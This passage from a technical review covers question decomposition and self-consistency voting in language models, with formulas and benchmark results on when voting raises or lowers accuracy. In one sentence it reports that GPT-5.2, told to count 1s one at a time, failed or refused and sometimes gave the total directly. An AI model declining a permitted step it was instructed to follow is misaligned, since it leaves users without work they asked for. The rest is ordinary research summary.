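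Later work points to the same difficulty. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, note that a model may skip a necessary sub-task or add irrelevant ones. For work that follows a known process, such as software development, they recommend a fixed, human-written list of sub-tasks, which saves planning and makes results vary less. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies badly posed sub-questions as one of the three main ways model reasoning fails when inferring rules from examples. One remedy it tried was a human-written template that has the model list the objects involved, propose a rule and check it. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains one model to write sub-questions that guide another.

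Splitting a question correctly may not be enough, because the model still needs the facts to answer each sub-question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that combine several facts. An incremental form of decomposition raised Llama 8B's accuracy on the Bamboogle question set from 21.3% to 48.0%, but lowered Qwen 8B's accuracy on another set, HotpotQA, from 21.7% to 16.4%.

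The model also has to follow the steps into which the problem is split. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to judge whether a string contained more 1s than 0s. Even when instructed to count the 1s one at a time, the model failed or refused to do so, and sometimes tried to give the total directly. It appeared to count reliably when its built-in reasoning was switched on.

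### Plans that can change along the way

In least-to-most prompting, the model writes a fixed list of sub-questions before it answers any of them. In *Reason from Future*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that the list may be wrong or incomplete, because the model writes it without the information that answering the sub-questions would produce.

The objection is stronger for some problems than for others. To find who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game, the model can follow a fixed plan of listing the field goals in that half, finding the longest, and then identifying who kicked it. It can write the third sub-question without knowing the distance, because the sub-question can refer to "the longest" and the earlier answers are in the prompt. A question about which venue hosted the most opponents is harder to plan, because the model has to list the venues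 and then count the opponents at each, so the number of sub-questions depends on the first answer.

Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, dealt with this by alternating the two stages. The model writes one simple question and answers it, then uses that answer to choose the next question, until it indicates that no more are needed. They tested the method on DROP with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Successive prompting scored 31.9 for word overlap with the correct answer, against 27.6 for chain of thought.

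Nearly half of that gain came from a calculator that handled the arithmetic. Without it, successive prompting scored 29.9, only 2.3 points above chain of thought. Dua and colleagues did not test least-to-most prompting, so their results do not show how much a revisable plan improves on a fixed one. Revising the plan also did not eliminate bad questions. Of 50 wrong answers, they attributed 30% to a poor choice of next question and 40% to a wrong answer to a simple question.

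They also pointed out that the right size for a sub-question depends on the model. If a model can answer "What was Barth's second field goal?" directly, splitting the question further only adds model calls and chances for error. They expected that newer models might not need decomposition for the questions in the study.

In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) also chose each question based on earlier answers, but sent it to a separate "handler", which can be a prompt with its own examples, an ordinary program or a search engine. This helps when a single step is too hard for the model. GPT-3 struggled to pick out a particular letter of a word, such as the third, so one handler split the word into numbered letters and another picked the right one.

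The steps can also be recursive. To reverse a long list, the system cuts it in half, reverses each half and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It can keep dividing the pieces until they are short enough for the model to reverse reliably. A least-to-most plan for such a task has to specify all the pieces at the start.

Khot and colleagues compared the methods on a harder letter task, in which the model had to join letters from a given position in each word. Their method beat both least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompting, scoring close to 100% even on lists longer than those in the examples. The separate handlers also gave the model more examples of each small skill, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a revisable plan. The handlers probably account for most of the gain, because the steps in this task are predictable from the start.

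### Least-to-most as a baseline in 2025

Xu and colleagues included least-to-most prompting in tests of their own method, Reason from Future, which keeps revising its plan. Their method starts from the goal, and the model identifies what information the last step requires. If the question is how long James took for the run in a triathlon, for example, the last step requires his total time and his times for the swim and the bike ride. The model works out one of these from the facts given, then checks again what is missing.

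The tests used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on four sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonQA and LogiQA.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Reason from Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| SVAMP | 80.5% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| ASDiv | 82.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | 32.8% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| CommonQA | 73.1% | 74.3% | 77.1% |
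| LogiQA | 41.8% | 42.9% | 45.2% |

Least-to-most prompting beat chain of thought on all six benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It compared better with chain of thought on school mathematics than it had in 2022. The largest gain came on SVAMP, whose problems take only one or two steps, so the number of steps cannot explain it. Perhaps listing the sub-questions helped this small model miss fewer details in the problem, but the tests did not isolate the cause. Xu and colleagues gave no least-to-most scores for the stronger model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 87.2% on GSM8K with chain of thought.

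In a more direct test of fixed plans, Llama 3 8B scored 69.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned backwards from the goal through the whole problem before doing any forward work. This was below plain chain of thought. When it alternated between planning and solving, it scored 83.8%. Planning all at once was clearly worse here, but the size of the gap may be specific to backward planning, since least-to-most prompting also fixes its plan at the start and scored 79.5%.

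### What each step can see

Dividing a problem among separate calls also risks leaving a later call without information it needs. In the DROP prompts, and in the GSM8K prompts with separate stages, Zhou and colleagues put the full passage or problem before the sub-questions and kept every earlier answer in the prompt. In decomposed prompting, each handler receives only its own question.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the effect of withholding the original problem from later steps. They tested a fixed sequence of four steps written by hand, not least-to-most prompting itself. The first step listed the quantities in a problem and what had to be found. In one version, each later step received only the previous step's output; in the other, it also received the original problem. They ran both versions on 200 problems from MATH-500.

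Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. A list of quantities can easily leave out how they are related. In the apple problem, "5 apples" and "2 apples" are not enough to solve it without the fact that Anna has 2 more than Elsa. In a similar three-step sequence, Bu and colleagues told the model to list the quantities and "every relationship stated between them". This reduced the accuracy lost by hiding the original problem from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

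Even when every step included the full problem, the four-step sequence solved fewer problems than one ordinary chain of thought. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% with one chain, 24 points more than with the better version of the sequence. The newer Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% in one call, 82.0% in four steps that included the full problem, and 45.0% in four steps that did not. Least-to-most prompting could do better, because the model writes a new list of steps for each problem, while these steps were the same for every problem. But a model that can already solve most of a benchmark in one chain has little to gain from following steps set by someone else.

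## Why does voting help on some questions and hurt on others?

Splitting up a question can change a model's answers, but self-consistency only counts the answers the model already gives. Its effect therefore depends on how often the model gives each answer to a question. Extra samples make the vote more accurate if the correct answer is the most common one, and less accurate if some wrong answer is more common.

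### The vote settles on the modal answer

With a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each possible answer to a question has a fixed probability. The most probable one is the modal answer. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, just as the share of sixes approaches one in six over many rolls of a fair die. With enough samples, the modal answer therefore gets the most votes, whether or not it is correct.

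The vote margin is the probability that a sample gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most likely wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the vote is right approaches 100% if the margin is positive and zero if it is negative. Apart from exact ties, a very large vote is therefore right if the model's most likely answer is correct and wrong otherwise.

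### A correct answer does not need a majority

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Although the model is wrong more often than right, the correct answer leads each wrong answer by a margin of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. If ties are broken at random, accuracy is 40.0% with one vote, 47.2% with three and 59.6% with five.

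If the 60% of samples that are wrong all give the same answer, the margin is −0.2. Accuracy is then 40.0% with one vote, 35.2% with three and 31.7% with five, and it tends to zero as more votes are added. With three votes, the chance of at least two correct ones is 35.2% whether the errors agree or scatter. But when they scatter, there is also a 36% chance of one correct vote and two different wrong ones. A random choice among those three is correct a third of the time, which adds 12 points to accuracy.

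Single-sample accuracy therefore does not determine how accurate a vote will be. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a question with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of these answers, drawn at random, is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

Scattered errors also matter in practice because they let the correct answer win without a majority. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but had more than half the votes on only 20%. Scattered errors may also help explain why PaLM gained more from voting on GSM8K than on StrategyQA, where errors cannot scatter because each yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

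### How fast the vote settles

Let p be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer, r the probability that it gives a particular wrong answer, and D the correct answer's lead in votes over that wrong answer. Each sample raises D by one with probability p, lowers it by one with probability r, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The wrong answer can win the vote only if D is zero or negative after m samples.

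A standard argument limits the chance of that. For any t > 0, the quantity e^(−tD) is at least 1 whenever D ≤ 0, so the probability that D ≤ 0 cannot exceed the average value of e^(−tD). Because the samples are independent, that average is

(p·e^(−t) + r·e^t + 1 − p − r)^m.

It is smallest when e^t = √(p/r), which gives

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ (1 − (√p − √r)²)^m.

Adding this up over all the wrong answers gives an upper bound on the total chance of error. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) states the bound using the strongest rival and multiplies by the number of wrong answers. In the example with six wrong answers at 10%, the chance of error with m samples is at most 6 × 0.9^m, which is 8.9% for 40 samples and under 0.02% for 100. The bound is loose for small votes, and below 18 samples it exceeds 100% and gives no information.

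Li and Long also give a bound for when the most likely answer is wrong. If that answer has probability r and the correct answer has probability p, a vote over m samples is correct with probability at most (1 − (√r − √p)²)^m. As m grows, the vote converges on the wrong answer exponentially fast, just as it would on the correct answer if that were the most likely.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a simpler and weaker bound. The chance that a vote of m samples misses the modal answer is at most the number of rival answers times e^(−mΔ²/2), where Δ is the modal answer's lead in probability. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that about 1/Δ² samples can still leave a substantial chance of failure. For example,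 if a model gives the right answer 51% of the time and a single wrong answer 49% of the time, a vote of about 2,500 samples is still wrong roughly 16% of the time.

### What two more votes change

When a question has only two options, an exact formula gives the effect of extra votes. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, and compare a vote of 2k − 1 samples with a vote of 2k + 1. The two extra votes can change the result only if the first 2k − 1 split k to k − 1.

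- If the wrong answer leads by one, two correct votes reverse the result. The probability of this is C(2k−1, k) · p^(k+1) · (1−p)^k, where C(2k−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of 2k − 1.
- If the correct answer leads by one, two wrong votes reverse the result. The probability of this is C(2k−1, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(k+1).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy:

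C(2k−1, k) · (2p − 1) · (p(1 − p))^k.

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when p is above 0.5, so every additional pair of votes helps, and negative when p is below 0.5, so every additional pair hurts. The factor p(1 − p) determines how quickly these changes shrink. It is largest at p = 0.5, so the changes shrink most slowly on questions where the model is close to evenly split.

Adding one vote to make the total even doesn't change accuracy on average. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives a short proof. Deleting one of four votes at random leaves three independent votes. A 3–1 or 4–0 result keeps the same winner, and a 2–2 tie goes either way with equal chance, as it would with a coin toss, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

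### A mixed set of questions

A real test contains questions of both kinds. Suppose p = 0.8 for half the questions in a two-option test and p = 0.4 for the other half.

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 59.8% |
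| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy on the whole set peaks at five votes, and by 17 votes it is lower than with a single sample. In the formula, the gain on the easier half is proportional to 0.6 × 0.16^k, and the loss on the harder half to 0.2 × 0.24^k. The gain is twice the loss at the first step, 1.33 times at the second and only 0.89 times at the third. Accuracy then falls because voting already gets nearly all the easier questions right, while extra votes still make more of the harder answers wrong.

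Accuracy on this set rises from one vote to three and again from three to five, but that does not guarantee that more votes would raise it further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says of self-consistency that "accuracy improves monotonically with N", the number of samples. This is true for a two-option question with p above 0.5, but not necessarily for a whole set.

### The rise and fall in real tests

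Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, appear to have been the first to report that a language model's accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions many times and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. Accuracy followed this pattern between 2 and 1,000 votes on one test, AVERITEC, which has 500 fact-checking questions with four options, such as "supported" and "not enough evidence".

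The researchers called a question easy if a vote over unlimited samples would get it right, and hard if the model's most common answer is wrong, even if a person might find the question simple. On one easy AVERITEC question, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer 67% of the time. On one hard question, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time. Slides for the conference talk, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, classify 53% of the questions in a physics test as easy and 47% as hard. More votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones.

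Chen, Davis and colleagues also predicted the whole curve for AVERITEC fairly well from results with 2 to 100 votes. Their method classifies each question as easy or hard by comparing the vote with the known answer. Given a set of solved examples, it can therefore help choose the number of votes for a type of task, but it cannot classify a new question whose answer is unknown.

The same paper has a theorem on when accuracy rises, falls or changes direction with more votes, for sets of two-option questions with one easy and one hard type. The conditions are wrong in at least one online version. The proof treats p(1 − p) as larger for the easy questions when the two values of p add up to more than 1, but it is smaller. With p values of 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.16 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones. As printed, the theorem implies that accuracy on the half-and-half set above will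 rise steadily, but it peaks at five votes.

The formula for two extra votes gives the correct conditions:

| | Three votes beat one | Three votes do worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions have p closer to 0.5 | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| Easy questions have p closer to 0.5 | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

With p = 0.8 on easy questions and p = 0.4 on hard ones, three votes beat one if more than a third of the questions are easy. The paper's simulations fit the corrected conditions. With p = 0.85 and p = 0.1, accuracy rose steadily when 60% of the questions were easy, but fell and then rose when 40% were. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's formula for the best number of votes. It gives 5.4 for the half-and-half set, which rounds to the correct value of five.

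### Which curves are possible

Liu extended the analysis to every possible mix of two-option questions and constructed five question sets, each with a single-sample accuracy of 75%. The formula gives the accuracy on each set when the vote uses more samples.

| Make-up of the set | 1 vote | 5 votes | 17 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 always right, 1/4 always wrong | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
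| 2/3 always right, 1/3 with p = 0.25 | 75.0% | 70.1% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| 7/12 always right, 5/24 with p = 0.6, 5/24 with p = 0.2 | 75.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| 7/10 with p = 0.9, 3/10 with p = 0.4 | 75.0% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| 24/49 always right, 25/49 with p = 0.51 | 75.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 100% |

A short trial could be misleading for several of these sets. In the third, voting scores below a single sample at five votes but overtakes it at 17. In the last, voting seems to barely help, although a large enough vote would get every question right. Liu proved that no finite number of trial votes can determine the long-run accuracy of an arbitrary set, because questions with p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 look almost the same until the vote is very large.

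In theory, a set with infinitely many types of question can have a curve that changes direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls add up to at most 50 percentage points. Different sets can also have the same curve. For example, equal numbers of questions with p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 average exactly 50% at every number of votes, and so do equal numbers with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. These results don't show how common reversals are on real tasks.

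*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives a test of whether three votes will beat one on two-option tasks, using only two calls per question. The user puts each question in a set with known answers to the model twice, then counts how many questions got exactly one right answer and how many got two wrong answers. If the first count is more than twice the second, three votes are more accurate than one for any mix of questions with those results. For example, if 30 questions got one right answer and 10 got none, voting should help, though counts this small leave room for chance.

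The check can miss a real gain. In the half-and-half set, the first count averages exactly twice the second, so the check does not guarantee a gain, yet three votes add 2.4 points. On two sets of two-option language questions, Liu showed gains of more than half a percentage point for some models. In one case, a model with lower single-sample accuracy overtook another after voting.

Questions with three or more options have no equally simple theory, because how voting affects accuracy depends on both the chance of a correct answer and how the errors divide among the wrong options.

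### Coverage rises even when the vote gets worse

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. If each sample for a question has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of m samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For any p above zero, this chance approaches 100% as m grows, even on questions where the vote converges on a wrong answer.

On the hard AVERITEC question, the samples are far more likely to include a correct answer than the vote is to select it. Each attempt has a 34% chance of being correct, so ten samples include at least one correct answer 98% of the time. But the leading wrong answer has a probability of 56%, so by Li and Long's bound, a vote over 100 samples is right at most about 6% of the time, even though those samples almost certainly include the correct answer.

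In Bay and Yearick's analysis of the small Llama model, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 was about 27%. Voting over about 64 samples raised this to 45%, and further samples added little. Coverage with 256 samples was 88%, so on about 43% of the problems at least one sample was correct but the vote did not select its answer. The gap was much smaller for a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the easier GSM8K, where coverage with 10,000 samples per problem was 100% and voting accuracy was 87%.

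Bay and Yearick call the share of questions whose most common answer is correct the "modal ceiling". Voting accuracy approaches this value as more answers are sampled, but it can exceed it before then. On the half-and-half set, accuracy reaches 63% before falling towards the ceiling of 50%.

Voting can fail because none of the samples is correct. Li and Long took nine samples per MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini, and the vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of the problems. The correct answer appeared in at least one sample but lost the vote on only 6.6% of all problems. In most of the other failures, none of the nine samples was correct. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have cut off some solutions that would have been correct.

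High coverage is also weak evidence of skill when there are few possible answers. Random guessing on a four-option test reaches 99% coverage with 16 samples. Coverage is useful only if something other than the vote, such as a verifier, can pick out the correct answer.

### Why independent samples can fail together

A common explanation for why voting fails is that the model's errors are not independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested models that cast votes on behalf of people. Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group. The paper concludes that the errors are "systematic rather than independent".

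Independent runs can make the same error. If a model has a 99.9% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, five independent runs will all give that answer 99.5% of the time. They agree because they all draw from the same distribution, which heavily favors that answer. The runs are still independent because, for anyone who already knows the probability, the result of one does not help predict the next.

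The idea that independent samples are enough for voting to help may come from a loose reading of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, act independently, and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. If a model has a probability of p = 0.4 of answering a two-option question correctly, repeated samples meet every premise except the probability above one half. Because the samples are independent, adding votes then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

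Pooling results across a whole test makes samples look correlated. In the half-and-half set, a random sample is correct 60% of the time, but after one correct answer, the next answer to the same question is correct 67% of the time, because the first result makes it more likely that the question is one of the easier ones. Among questions with the same p, the correlation disappears.

Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of correlation for the small Llama model, using five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem. Across the test, the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same problem was about 0.40. Almost all of this came from some problems being harder than others, and differences between sessions on the same problem contributed only about 0.0007. The larger figure matters for measuring a benchmark score precisely, because many samples of one problem provide little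 information about the others, but it does not limit how quickly the vote on a single problem settles.

Some systems make samples depend on each other, for example by showing a model its earlier answers before it tries again. But with ordinary repeated sampling, making the samples more independent cannot fix voting on a question where the model's most likely answer is wrong. The correct answer has to become more likely than any other answer, which requires changing the prompt, the model or the information the model has.

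## Where has voting failed in tests?

In theory, a large vote is wrong on every question where the model's most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Two small models not trained to reason, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

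| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy with a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered expected accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

### How most questions can lose while the average rises

With one sample, the expected accuracy on a question is the share of samples that are correct. With 64 votes, it is close to 0% or 100%, because the vote uses nearly all the samples and usually has a clear winner. If 5% of the samples are correct, voting lowers the expected accuracy from 5% to 0%. Bahuguna counts this as harm, although a single sample would also be wrong 95% of the time.

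Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is right 10% of the time on six of them, 70% of the time on three and always on the last one, so its average accuracy is 37%. A large vote lowers accuracy to 0% on the six hard questions and raises it to 100% on the three easier ones. The average rises to 40% because each gain is three times as large as each loss.

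The high rates of harm therefore mostly reflect how weak the two models are on this test. The 64-sample vote chose a wrong answer on 125 questions for Qwen and 136 for Llama, and accuracy fell on 112 questions for Qwen and 130 for Llama. Most of the difference comes from questions with no correct samples, where accuracy was already zero. If a model's vote over many samples is right on 90% of questions, voting can lower accuracy on only about 10%.

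Some of the largest losses may also be due to chance. For Qwen to lose 47 points on a question, at least 47% of its samples had to be correct, so the winning wrong answer had at most 53%. Another 64 samples could easily have reversed such a close result.

Bahuguna drew the hypotheses from 47 of the questions and fixed the predictions before analysing the other 151, to guard against finding a pattern by chance. One prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions for both models. It did so on 60.3% for one model and 65.6% for the other. The threshold was lenient, since the rates in the first 47 questions were already about 45% and 66%.

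Voting left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged at 31.8% on the 151 later questions. All of Qwen's average gain came from the first 47 questions, which were easier. Llama's single answers were barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA's wrong options are also meant to look plausible, so a model is more likely to settle on one. These results provide little evidence about stronger models or other kinds of question.

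*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three stronger models, all open reasoning models, on 150 competition mathematics problems. The majority vote over 16 samples from each model was right 78.4% of the time on average. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

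Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the votes with eight more responses from the same model. They replaced the original answer only if enough of the new responses agreed on a different one. Requiring seven of the eight to agree never changed a vote. They also had the model write eight programs to solve the problem instead. Requiring at least six of those to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

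### Three signals that did not show when to vote

Voting would do less harm if users could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna used the known answers to pick the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64. Average accuracy rose to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures overstate what is achievable, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score the result. Bahuguna estimates that a perfect choice would gain 10 to 12 points over a single sample for Qwen, and 11 to 14 for Llama. Three signals that need no answer key failed to help, apparently for different reasons.

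One rule was to take eight samples and accept the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise to take a full vote of 64. This saved some samples but did not avoid the harm from voting. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, nearly identical to always using 64 votes.

High agreement among samples was weak evidence of a correct answer. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6% (10 of 35), slightly below the 30.4% (24 of 79) it scored on the questions where its samples agreed least. The Llama counts are too small to show that more agreement made it less accurate.

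Bahuguna found no explanation for the failure of agreement and left it as an open problem. Althoubi offers a partial one, which is that a model's wrong answers tend to gather on one option. When Qwen3-8B answered GPQA Diamond with its trained reasoning switched off, two wrong answers to the same question matched about 65% of the time. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. (A later section covers how trained reasoning affects this.)

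A second rule used token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the average entropy of four answers was low, which suggests confidence, the rule accepted the most common answer. Otherwise, it took 64 votes. The rule was no more accurate than always taking 64 votes.

Bahuguna's explanation is that the average entropy mostly reflected uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "so" or "thus", and hardly any uncertainty about the answer. Qwen's responses were about 602 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer letter. Removing that token changed the average entropy only from 0.2350 to 0.2354.

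The **answer-token margin** is the log-probability of the answer letter the model wrote minus that of the next most likely option. Bahuguna measured it on a new set of 64 samples per question from Qwen. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one.

Bahuguna's explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. If a chain ends with "this matches option C, so the answer is", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the calculation was wrong. This is an inference, because the test did not observe when the answer was settled. But Bahuguna had predicted large margins and confirmed them on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

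The margin carried some information across the whole test, where it was above 10 for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But it did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which is the comparison a user needs when choosing between conflicting samples. Bahuguna did not build a voting rule around the margin, so a more elaborate use of it might still work.

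The evidence against the agreement rule is also weaker than its flat accuracy suggests. Bahuguna had predicted that the rule would capture at most 10% of the improvement available over a vote of 64. The estimates were 0.8% for Qwen and −1.6% for Llama, but the confidence intervals ran from about −90% to about +70%, so the rule could still help substantially.

### When the evidence is in the wrong place

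A model can also settle on a wrong answer because of where the evidence appears in a long prompt. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and six open models (three Llama and three Qwen) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models summarized long texts or answered questions about them in seven tasks, with average text lengths from about 3,600 to 18,400 words.

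For each task, Byerly and Khashabi compared one greedy answer with a result chosen from eight samples at temperature 1. Only three of the 56 combinations of model and task improved by a statistically significant amount. On questions about scientific papers, scored by word overlap with the correct answer, GPT-4o improved from 48.2 to 51.5. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.1 to 32.0 on the same questions, which they blamed on the model's failure to follow instructions.

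However, only one of these tests, QuALITY, used a majority vote. It asks multiple-choice questions about stories. For the other tests, which required summaries or free-text answers, GPT-4o chose among the eight samples by universal self-consistency. With voting, none of the eight models clearly improved on QuALITY, and most scores changed by about a point or less. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell by 4.3 to 7.8 points (95% confidence interval).

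The question-answering prompts also told the models not to explain their answers, so the samples had no written reasoning to vary. Comparing greedy answers with samples at temperature 1 may also have added to the losses. The tests do not show how well voting over full chains of thought would work on long documents.

Byerly and Khashabi isolated the effect of position in a more controlled experiment. They gave models real search queries with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at the beginning, middle or end. The model had to answer the question in one version and name the document containing the answer in the other.

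The models answered questions best when the relevant document came first or last. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was about 15% lower when that document was in the middle. When the models had to name the relevant document, they did worse the later it appeared, and accuracy dropped by about 40% if it was in the final third. When it came at the end of 30 documents, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples identified it.

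In one example, the question was who wrote the first declaration of human rights. The expected answer was Cyrus, from the last of 20 documents, which is about an ancient Persian cylinder. Seven of eight samples instead gave John Peters Humphrey, who appears in the first document as the drafter of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This example is not clear evidence of position bias, because that answer could also come from interpreting the question as being about the Universal Declaration. The experiment in which the same document was placed at different positions is much stronger evidence.

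The effect of position grew with the number of documents. Combining samples generally lowered larger models' scores less, though it rarely raised them. On summaries of government reports, it lowered the score for word overlap with a reference summary by 5.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.7 for the 72-billion one.

Going from 8 to 16 samples raised question-answering accuracy by less than a point and made models worse at naming the right document. Byerly and Khashabi describe the errors as correlated, though independent samples can also share a position bias.

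Changing the prompt is a more promising remedy. Putting the question both before and after the documents improved results by 2 to 3 points when the evidence came early, but by less when it came later. Another option is to shuffle the documents before each sample so that the evidence appears in different places, but Byerly and Khashabi did not test this.

Order can affect results on short prompts too. In one multiple-choice test that Althoubi describes, shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 50% to 29%. Before the shuffle, some of the samples had agreed because of an option's position rather than its content.

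### When there are only three votes

In *Batch-of-Thought*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared their method, which has a model review several questions together, with a three-sample vote. On the full set of 448 GPQA questions, GPT-4o scored 43.9% with one answer and 41.4% with the vote, which cost about three times as much. On Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two options per question, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 87.0% with the vote.

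The loss on GPQA is only about 11 questions. The single answer used a temperature of 0 and the votes used 0.7, so some of the loss may have come from the higher temperature rather than from voting. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to noise from having so few samples. With three votes on a four-option question, each sample can give a different answer, and the result then depends on the rule for breaking ties.

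Voting among three answers helped slightly when GPT-4o criticised and revised each answer before the vote. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.7% on GPQA and from 87.9% to 88.9% on Winogrande. Because the results are mixed, they do not establish that three votes generally reduce accuracy.

### When answers are cut off or misread

A vote can also fail because the models do not finish their answers. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, gave 15 competition mathematics problems to three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. Each model answered each problem once with greedy decoding, and Rathva took the vote across the three models, so this did not test self-consistency itself.

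Rathva found that voting corrected no errors and turned one correct answer into a wrong one. But a limit of 4,096 tokens per response cut off 33 of the 45 responses, and none of those counted as correct. Of the 12 that finished, 11 were correct. On ten of the problems, all three models were marked wrong, so voting had no correct answer to choose.

Software can make this worse by treating an unfinished calculation as an answer. On one problem, where the correct answer was 797, QwQ ran out of tokens and the software extracted 16,777,192, a number from the middle of its working. With a longer limit of 8,192 tokens, QwQ finished but answered 34, even though its own check had just shown that 34 was wrong.

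Some errors were also shared between models. On another problem, all three models gave 196 instead of 756 after making the same invalid step. (A later section covers how often different models make the same mistakes.)

Fifteen problems are too few to show how often voting works. Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to cut-off answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 91%. If voting corrected 20% of errors, a test with 11 independent errors would still show no corrections about 9% of the time. Because the token limit was low, the test also provides very little evidence about voting between reasoning models that have enough tokens to finish.

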